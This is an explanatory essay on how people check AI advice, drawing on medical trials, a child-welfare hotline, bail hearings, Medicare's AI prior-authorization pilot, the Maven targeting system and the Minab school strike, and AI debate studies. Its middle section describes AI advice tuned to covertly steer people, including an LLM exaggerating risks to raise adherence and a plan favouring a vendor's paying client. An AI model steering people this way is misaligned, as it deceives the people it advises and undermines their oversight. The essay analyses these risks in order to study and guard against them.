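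The physicians did this partly by adjusting the advice. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and these choices were optimal far more often than treatments further away. Some said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. But physicians with the advice also chose the exact treatment it recommended more often than those without it, by about as much when the advice was poor as when it was good.

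Two other formats worked less well. Physicians who saw a list of options to consider made an optimal choice 47.9% of the time, and those who saw a list of options to avoid did so 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than the group with one recommendation. These physicians also seemed less able to tell good advice from bad, although the lists were supposed to leave more room for independent judgement.

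The mixture formula leaves out this kind of adjustment because it covers only people who follow the recommendation or return to their usual practice. It does not cover a physician who reads a poor plan and thinks of a better one.

### Advice that allows for departures

If a planner can predict how people will depart from its advice, it can choose advice that works anyway. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method replaces each action in the planning problem with what will probably happen if the system recommends it. At 50% adherence, for example, the method treats recommending a blood test as a 50% chance that staff do the test. The result is an ordinary planning problem, which standard algorithms can solve efficiently.

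In the hospital example, the best advice is to keep the old drug unless adherence is above 95%. The new drug is better, but recommending it at lower adherence makes patients worse off. In general, the best advice that accounts for adherence never does worse than usual practice, and its results never get worse as adherence rises. When adherence is close enough to 100%, the best advice is the same as it would be for people who follow all of it.

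These guarantees hold only if the planner has accurate information about people's adherence, their usual practice and the effects of each action. If the hospital's AI estimates adherence at 97% when the actual rate is 90%, it will recommend the new drug and lower the average result from 0.5 to 0.455.

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms that learn from experience how likely people are to follow advice. One starts by assuming that people follow all of it, then lowers its estimates based on what they do. This likelihood can differ between situations and actions, so the system can learn, for example, that doctors accept its advice about doses but not about tests.

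The system can also withhold advice. Chen and colleagues apply a small penalty for each piece of advice, so the system gives advice only when it predicts an improvement in the outcome at least as large as the penalty. It gives none to an expert who is already doing well, or to someone who is doing badly but would ignore it. This could reduce the many alerts that clinicians learn to dismiss, though the person who ignores advice may be the one who most needs it.

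### The same calculation can steer people

Systems that allow for people's reactions and systems that covertly steer their readers both rank their recommendations by what will happen once people see them.

Take a financial adviser whose client holds 20% of their savings in shares. The adviser thinks 40% would be best for the client, but expects them to move only halfway towards any recommendation, as the Korean savers did on average. The adviser should therefore recommend 60%. If *w* is the share of the distance that the client will move, the rule is

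advice = current position + (target − current position) / *w*

Now suppose the adviser earns a commission on shares and wants the client to hold 50%. Under the same rule, the adviser recommends 80%. The client can't tell from the recommendation which target the adviser had in mind.

Several systems already make calculations of this kind. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) considers an adviser who expects people to combine the advice with a predictable signal from another source. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) trains a system to choose which information to show people, a choice that a dishonest seller also makes. *When not to help* (2025) describes an AI that sometimes withholds advice to keep people engaged in the long run, even though the advice in the model is always right. Someone who makes a mistake while the AI is withholding advice might accept the reason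 for withholding it, but only if they knew that reason.

#### What a shared goal changes

If the target is the client's own, recommending 60% isn't hidden steering, but it is still misleading because the adviser doesn't believe 60% is best. A client who follows the recommendation exactly will take more risk than either of them wants.

Some people can also lose out when a system relies on averages, even if everyone shares the same goal. If the hospital's AI recommends the old drug because staff often forget the blood test, a patient who would have made sure to get the test misses a slightly better treatment. A system that predicts adherence from a patient's age or income could withhold better treatments from whole groups of people because others like them missed appointments.

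#### What disclosure changes

The hospital's advice still works if the AI explains the reasons for it. The new drug is better when the patient gets a blood test, but about half of the tests at this hospital don't happen, so the old drug is safer. The staff can check the claim about missed tests, and the patient can promise to come back for the test. If they can make sure the test happens, the AI should change its recommendation.

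The adviser's inflated figure stops working if the client learns that the adviser said 60% to get 40%, because the client will then choose 40% or stop trusting the adviser. This suggests testing advice that allows for people's reactions by asking whether it would still work if they knew how the system had chosen it.

A general notice that the system adapts its advice would probably achieve little, since the warning and labels in the bookshop experiment barely changed what readers bought. A checker needs to see the plan the system would recommend to someone who followed it fully, the plan it actually recommends, and the adherence it assumed. Without the full-adherence plan, a good checker might reject the old drug as a medical mistake, or approve 60% in shares in the belief that it was the system's unadjusted advice.

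How freely a system can word its advice also matters. Chen and colleagues' systems can only recommend an action or give no advice, and they aren't designed to change how people usually behave. An LLM can phrase the same recommendation in many ways. If developers train it on what people do after reading its advice, it may learn to exaggerate a risk because frightened patients are more likely to take their tablets. Developers could limit this by letting expected adherence influence which action the system recommends, but not how it describes the evidence.

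## What happened when officials and soldiers acted on a system's advice?

Some government software sets a default action based on a score and lets officials override it. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode the default in about a third of the cases the software marked for investigation. A fault in the software later let researchers test whether staff had overridden it in the right cases.

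### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

Screeners at the hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse social workers should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical model that uses public records to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home or someone will report the child again. The screener sees a score from 1 to 20. When the score for removal reaches 18, the software labels the investigation mandatory, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

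The database sometimes supplied zeros instead of facts about a family, so the score on the screen could be too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. It covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the county had to investigate by law.

The screeners used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they got it, probably because the county investigates as many as its staff can handle. But they chose different reports. Among cases that would have received the mandatory label if the data had been correct, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

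They also resisted some of the tool's mistakes. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it mislabelled because of the fault. If a wrong label counts as a bad plan, their catch rate was 43%. Their false rejection rate was at most 34%, since they must have investigated more than 66% of the correctly labelled cases. These rates are only slightly better than chance and imply a sensitivity of at least 0.24, compared with 1.09 for the checker in the worked example at the start.

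The screeners did much better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated reports that deserved the mandatory label at roughly the same rate however low the displayed score was, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations tended to support the screeners' decisions. For displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low and after 15% of the others.

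The screeners could have done all this without noticing a fault. They had heard the call and could open the family's records, which contained the correct facts. An opinion based on the call and the records would often be closer to the correct score than to the one on the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these screeners had learned the job without the tool, and that people hired later might not do as well.

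"Wrong" here means only that the software displayed something different from what the model should have calculated. Most of the errors were small, so a case just below the threshold might have deserved a visit anyway. That may explain why the screeners seemed poor at catching wrong labels.

### Bail hearings in Dane County

The hotline study compared cases that differed in many ways besides the score. An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided that problem by showing judges an algorithm's advice in a randomly chosen half of cases.

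After an arrest, a judge there either releases the person on a signature, which is a promise to return to court, or requires cash bail first. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The table is calculated from their counts.

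| | Judge did not see the advice (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge required it when the algorithm recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge required it when the algorithm did not | 15% | 11% |
| Judge and algorithm disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The algorithm's advice changed which people had to pay bail, but not how many. With the advice, judges' decisions matched the algorithm's recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often, but still differed from them in almost a quarter of cases.

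#### Measuring mistakes that nobody sees

It is harder to measure whether the judges' decisions improved. A judge can err by releasing someone who then offends, or by requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The second mistake goes undetected because nobody sees what that person would have done if released on a signature alone.

Random assignment gets around this. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the advice, judges release 750 on a signature, of whom 150 offend and 600 do not. With it, they release 740, of whom 130 offend and 610 do not. Let *N* be the number in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows *N*, but chance made the groups alike, so it is about the same in both. The total number of mistakes is

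- without the advice: 150 + (*N* − 600) = *N* − 450
- with the advice: 130 + (*N* − 610) = *N* − 480

The advice therefore prevents 30 mistakes per 1,000 cases, whatever *N* is. The same reasoning works if a violent crime counts for more than an unnecessary demand for bail.

In the real data, the advice did not significantly change the judges' error rate. Using the algorithm alone would have done worse, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who posed no risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with an LLM, which did worse too.

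The Dane County judges were better than the algorithm but gained nothing from its help, unlike the average pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. This is possibly because the algorithm used only age and criminal history, which the judges could probably see anyway. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

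Bail and child welfare decisions also differ from diagnosis because they depend on predictions that nobody can check at the time. An X-ray may show today whether a patient has pneumonia, but nobody at a bail hearing can look up what the defendant will do next month. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis-like tasks. In predictions about people, they have more often found the opposite, algorithm aversion, where people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

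### Advice that fits a stereotype

An official might also follow a tool more readily when its advice confirms a prejudice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. They tested for it in the Netherlands and reported the results in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023).

Their first experiment, with 605 participants, compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants followed the two about equally, even when other information suggested that the advice was wrong. This supports the objection that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised about physicians.

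The 904 participants in the second experiment were more likely to follow negative advice about a person when it matched a stereotype of that person's ethnic group, a pattern called selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the timing mattered, because they ran it soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, with the help of a risk model that counted foreign nationality against applicants. Officials who had just read about this may have been unusually careful. Civil servants may also be less prone to selective adherence than the public, or they may have given the answers they thought they should. The study is therefore weaker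 evidence about officials than about people in general.

Evidence from real decisions is also mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's finding that Kentucky judges setting bail overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the way screeners followed the mandatory label did not add to racial disparities.

If selective adherence occurs, even a tool with equal error rates across groups can produce unequal results. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly flags 100 native-born families and 100 immigrant families. If officials clear 60 of the first group and only 30 of the second, 40 native-born families and 70 immigrant families face a wrongful investigation. The overall share of wrong flags that officials caught, 45%, would not show this difference.

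### Who says no in Medicare's AI pilot?

Unlike the screeners and judges, who had no financial stake in agreeing with their software, the companies that run a new US programme have a financial stake in one of the two answers.

Medicare is the federal health insurance for older Americans and some people with disabilities. Under traditional Medicare, doctors have rarely needed permission before treating a patient. Since 1 January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has required them to request approval for certain treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These include steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, which the government considers prone to waste. Six private companies review the requests. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, explains that the companies' AI assesses whether a treatment is clinically appropriate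 and meets Medicare's coverage rules.

Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the software can propose a denial, but a human clinician must review every one. The company's pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to a government audit Hanson quotes. If the patient wins an appeal, the company loses its payment for that case.

#### What a wrong denial costs the company

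The loss of payment is a real penalty, but it works only when patients appeal. If *a* is the share of wrongly denied patients who appeal and *w* is the share of those who win, the company keeps its payment for a fraction

1 − *aw*

of its wrong denials. Suppose that 10% appeal and 80% of them win. The company then keeps its payment for 92% of its wrong denials. Even if half of the patients appealed, it would keep 60%.

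Even if the clinician who reviews the denials is careful and honest, the company can influence how many requests its software marks for denial and how long the clinician has for each. The two safeguards also don't cover undecided requests, which need no clinician's signature. A patient who gives up waiting for a decision may go without the treatment, just as if a clinician had refused it.

#### What the records show

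Delay has been a large part of the trouble. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and released about 1,000 pages in September 2026. The group's own account, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), describes widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. The figures from the lawsuit include 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait (Terzo, 2026, *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*). Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the pilot "horrendous".

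Between January and March, the agency that runs Medicare wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned, according to Hanson. These letters are better evidence than complaints alone, because the agency designed the pilot and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the pilot's faults.

The pilot has also reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six states with others over the first six months. Steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data include patients with other insurance, so the fall among Medicare patients was probably larger. If Medicare patients made up half of those receiving injections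 and nothing changed for the others, their injections would have fallen by about 30%.

These figures can't show how well the clinicians check the software's proposed denials. The fall in treatment combines care that reviewers refused, care that patients were still waiting for and care that doctors never requested because of the paperwork. Some of that care was presumably wasteful, and Medicare intended to cut it. Of the 5,944 denials, 50 could have been wrong, or 3,000. To estimate what share of the software's wrong denials the clinicians catch, Medicare would need to record how often they overruled a proposed denial, then have independent doctors judge a sample of both the denials that were issued and those that were overruled.

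### Maven and the school in Minab

A patient in the Medicare pilot can appeal a wrong decision and may still get the treatment, but people harmed by a wrong decision in war usually have no such chance.

The Maven Smart System, built mostly by the company Palantir, is the US military's main software for finding and choosing targets. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the software combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. A user can select a target, compare a ranked list of the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. LLMs answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action.

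The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, the United States used the Maven software to help strike more than 1,000 targets. According to CSIS, that was ten times as many as had been possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the software identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

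On that first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports 123 children killed, and a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all.

#### How the school stayed on the list

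The fullest account comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed officials familiar with an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that US databases still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Yet satellite images showed that the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances.

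*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter that campaigns against President Trump's movement, gives more of Bloomberg's findings. The walls were up by 2017, and an image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019, seven years before the strike, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. As a result, the correction never reached the people who approved targets.

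A checker who compared the target with its database entry would have missed the error, because the entry itself was wrong. The validator in the hernia example failed the same way when the patient's file left out the heart valve. A recent satellite image might have shown the playground, but the checker would have needed time and a reason to look at one.

Staff built and vetted target lists in minutes, a job that had once taken hours, according to Erfan's summary. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm by about 90%, and the team at US Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike.

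Some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them if the intelligence about a site was old or inconsistent, but it gave no warning about Minab. If the account is right, this was an error of omission. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The account and Palantir's statement could both be true. If staff relied on the software to catch outdated records and the company had not built it to do so, nobody was checking for them.

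Erfan reports that Palantir has since added a function that looks for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that reviewers missed. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes suggest that such checks were possible, but they don't prove that earlier checks would have saved the school.

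#### What remains unestablished

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. Chennamkulath and Erfan both rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

AI's part in choosing the school is still unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, and if they are, Minab was a failure of human checking. Maven's LLM at the time was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026).

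It is also unknown whether a slower process without AI would have spared the school. A database that wrongly lists a school as a military site can also mislead people who work without AI. O'Connor recalls that the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. To learn what difference AI made, investigators would need to know who approved the Minab target, what that person saw on the screen and how long they looked.

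#### How much time was there for each target?

The pace of the first day puts some limits on the answer. The time available for each target is

(number of reviewers × hours each one works) / number of targets

The table applies this to 1,000 targets and assumes that reviewers work without breaks, have no other tasks and reject nothing. The figure of 20 people comes from an exercise in 2023–24, not from the Iran war. According to CSIS, a targeting team of roughly that size in the exercise matched a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

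| Who reviews the targets | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| One approver for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 people for 12 hours each | 14 minutes of one person's time |
| 20 people for 12 hours a day over three days | 43 minutes |
| 200 people for 12 hours each | 2.4 hours |
| 2,000 people for 12 hours each | 24 hours |

These times are generous in some ways. If reviewers rejected one proposal in five, they would need to examine 1,250 to approve 1,000, which would cut every time by a fifth. If two people had to check each target separately, each check would get half the time. The team must also choose weapons and plan the strikes in the same hours. A single approver may have faced an even faster pace at the start. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* gives a figure equivalent to one strike every 48 seconds.

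The table could be too pessimistic, mainly because the military may have reviewed many targets long before the war. A known air base does not need a new investigation on the morning of an attack. But an early review protects people only if somebody later checks that nothing has changed, and at Minab the problem was outdated information. The one remaining civilian-harm specialist at Central Command would have had 43 seconds per target to check 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift.

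If a proper check takes four hours, checking 1,000 targets takes 4,000 hours, or about 333 people working one 12-hour shift each. Software can reduce that by gathering the evidence. Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, estimated that his colleagues had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but the exercise it cites measured how much work a small team could do, not how many planted errors the team caught.

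Even a low error rate also produces many mistakes when forces strike many targets. US and Israeli forces had struck about 13,000 targets after a month, according to O'Connor. If 1% of proposed targets were wrong, and reviewers caught 60% of those and rejected no correct ones, about 52 of the 13,000 targets struck would be wrong. If the error rate halved but forces struck twice as many targets, that number would stay about the same.

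In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no sign that early military AI reduced civilian harm from strikes during an earlier war in Somalia. Harm increased after the AI was introduced, but other things may have changed over the same period, so this does not show that AI caused the increase.

### What a clinic has that these offices lack

A clinician who doubts an AI's plan can ask the patient another question or take a pulse. The hotline screeners could similarly check the tool against the call itself, and they were good at catching its underestimates. A person who reviews a Medicare request or a target usually has only a file. If the software works from the same file, an error in that file may mislead both the software and the reviewer.

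Allegheny County matched the number of investigations to its staff, so screeners could close some cases when there were too many. But in the opening attack on Iran, commanders set the scale of the assault, and reviewers had to fit their work into the time left. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that such short review windows mean that "mistakes will be made".

The people who approve these decisions rarely suffer the consequences. This is partly true in medicine, though a clinician may have to face the patient the next week. A judge may face public anger for releasing someone who commits a violent crime, but almost no consequences for setting unnecessary bail. That gives judges a reason to be strict whether or not the software agrees. Rules can also favor one decision over another. In Allegheny County, closing a high-scoring case took extra work, while in the Medicare pilot,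 a denial requires a clinician.

Deciders also learn about some of their mistakes and not others.

| Decider | Mistake that may come to light | Mistake that usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Call screener | An investigation that finds nothing | A closed report about a child in danger, if nobody calls again |
| Judge | Release of someone who then offends | Bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble |
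| Medicare reviewer | A denial that the patient appeals | A denial that the patient accepts |
| Targeting officer | A strike that investigators or journalists document | A strike on civilians whom the military records as fighters |

Someone who sees only one kind of mistake tends to guard against that kind. A judge who hears only about releases that went wrong will probably become stricter, and an algorithm trained on the judge's decisions could reproduce that strictness.

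Maven's users can watch a target through drones and satellites after a strike. The images can show whether a building is still standing, but not necessarily who was inside. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed its review of the intelligence behind the Minab strike.

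Even a prompt review of every strike might not show how well people check AI-generated targets. A military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without a record of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare the error rate for targets that software proposed with the rate for targets that people found.

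## Which ways of checking a plan help?

Organisations can give checkers more help than a file and a deadline, from a simple warning to a second plan made by somebody else.

Suppose a city asks an LLM for a heatwave plan. The plan opens ten libraries as cooling centres, lends electric fans to older residents, has volunteers phone 5,000 people over 75 who live alone, and sends residents who live far from a library to a shopping centre. It has four faults:

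- It lends fans for homes that will be hotter than 40°C, where a fan can heat the body instead of cooling it.
- One library's air conditioning broke in spring, but the city's database still lists it as working.
- The plan assumes that 60% of people will answer the phone, when only 40% will.
- The shopping centre pays the software's vendor for each visitor, and a public sports hall is closer to most of the people who would go there.

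The shopping centre is a case of hidden steering, and the other faults are honest mistakes.

### Warnings and nudges

Warnings and nudges both take almost no effort to add. A nudge is a small change in presentation that leaves people free to choose. Qazi's team turned to a nudge for its second trial, with 72 physicians.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a trial in which 186 medical students were given three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. They rarely switched even without the notice, so it had little room to reduce switching. The trial was also too small to rule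 out a large effect in either direction, and because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, it can't show whether switching was a mistake.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two tasks with right answers: solving logic problems from a law school admission test and estimating how many beans were in a jar. Each person answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. Some people saw a disclaimer, some saw highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and some got guidance that left out the answer.

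These changes made people follow bad advice less often, but mostly by making them follow all advice less often. They had less effect on people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The disclaimer helped people decide when to rely on the advice, but only on the logic problems. Withholding the answer made people better at sticking to their own correct judgements, but they took much longer. People also tended to gain more confidence when they had wrongly trusted or wrongly rejected the advice.

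A fixed warning looks the same next to a good plan and a bad one, so it can't help a reader tell them apart unless it prompts them to look at something else. A cue that varies with the plan is more likely to help. In one experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The paper suggests that software could find and highlight such inconsistencies. That software would not flag the city's shopping centre, because nothing in the plan contradicts it.

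### Who should go first?

Many designers expect people to check better if they form a judgement before seeing the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared judging before and after seeing the AI's answer, with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a collaborator. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The other group solved the case first, pasted their answers into the system, and could then revise them. The system could also show a table of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of both.

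| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The score without AI comes from the first answers of the physicians who worked before seeing the AI. The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only differences of about ten points or more. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

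That doesn't mean those physicians checked the AI better. Nobody planted errors in the advice, and the AI alone scored higher than the physicians did without it, so copying it more would usually have raised their scores too. In the heart-sound trial, where the AI did fail, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found no overall benefit from judging first.

The trial also found that the physician's answers sometimes influenced the AI, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's first diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI had not seen them and in 48% when it had. The AI's agreement may therefore reflect the physician's own opinion rather than independently confirm it. To avoid this, the physician and the AI could each record an answer before seeing the other's.

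Asking people to form their own view before they see the AI's may help more with plans than these trials suggest, because it can reveal what a plan leaves out. For example, a nurse who lists what any heatwave plan needs before reading the city's may write "somewhere cool to sleep" and then notice that the libraries it relies on for cooling close at six. If the nurse read the plan's ten pages about libraries and fans first, they might not think about where people will sleep.

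### Explanations people can check

An explanation can give the checker something to examine, or just make the plan more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three formats of AI advice on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. A control group had no AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

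| Format | AI's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was wrong as well. For the ranked list, the table counts only the AI's first choice.

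Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the AI's errors. It helped much more than the ranked list did, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of the reasoning's advantage came from the AI being more accurate, since it was right for one more patient in every 20 when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the AI's correctness, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the patients for whom the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format.

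The ranked list did badly, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid fixing on one answer too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. The exact percentages are uncertain because the AI was wrong about different patients in each format, and about only four to seven of them. A plan that presents several options may also keep people from thinking of others, particularly if the proposer has a reason to leave one out.

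#### The maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it helps people verify the answer. For example, if an AI says only that a maze has a route to the exit, a person must trust it or solve the maze, but if the AI draws the route, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations in the research the paper reviews don't help people verify the answer in this way. Some list the factors that influenced the AI most, but a reader can find those factors sensible without learning whether the answer is right.

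Fok and Weld's table covers 29 tasks from published studies. In five, the explanation helped people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known, so the table may somewhat overstate the pattern.

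When checking is quick and reliable, even a poor AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time on a task where the AI is right 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they accept its correct answers and solve the rest themselves, which raises their accuracy to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

The maze example also shows that an explanation can leave some answers unverified. A route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a route to one exit proves only that people can reach it. Fok and Weld expect that people would need the shortest route to each one.

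The city has the same problem with the shopping centre. A checker can easily verify that it is air-conditioned and open until ten, but that doesn't show that it is the best choice. A table of every cool public building, with its opening hours and its distance from the people who need it, would show the checker that the sports hall is closer. Checkers should ask for this kind of explanation whenever a plan claims that one option is best.

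### Critics and debate

An AI critic reads a plan and lists its faults. As Christiano pointed out, a person can often verify a fault that they would never have found themselves. The critic therefore helps more when the person checking the plan can test the objections.

Suppose a critic reviews the 1,000 plans from the start, of which 100 are bad. It finds a real fault in 70 of the bad plans and raises a groundless objection to 270 of the 900 good ones. A checker who looks into every objection and judges nine in ten correctly rejects 63 bad plans and 27 good ones, for a catch rate of 63% and a false rejection rate of 3%. A checker who can't test the objections and accepts them all rejects 70 bad plans and 270 good ones. Of the 660 plans that draw no objection, 30 are bad, so the lack of an objection only lowers the chance that a plan is bad from 10% to about 4.5%.

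#### How a debate works

In a debate, two AIs defend opposing answers in front of a judge, who chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 for overseeing AI that is more capable than its judges. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier studies of debate. In early experiments, short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text. In 2023, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. When the debaters had no such text, judges who read debates did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one.

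Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of up to 100 words. For example, one copy might argue that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, and the other that the policy only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

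Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI that argued for one answer made no clear difference: accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. These results are better evidence for debate than most earlier work, but the effect is modest. Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%, and 57.6% is not clearly better than that in a group of this size. The judges who read debates also started ten points lower than the others, which left them more room to improve.

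Adding judges helped, as long as they didn't have to agree. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers by vote, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when groups talked after reading a debate. A city could copy the voting method cheaply by having several people read the debate separately and vote before the meeting.

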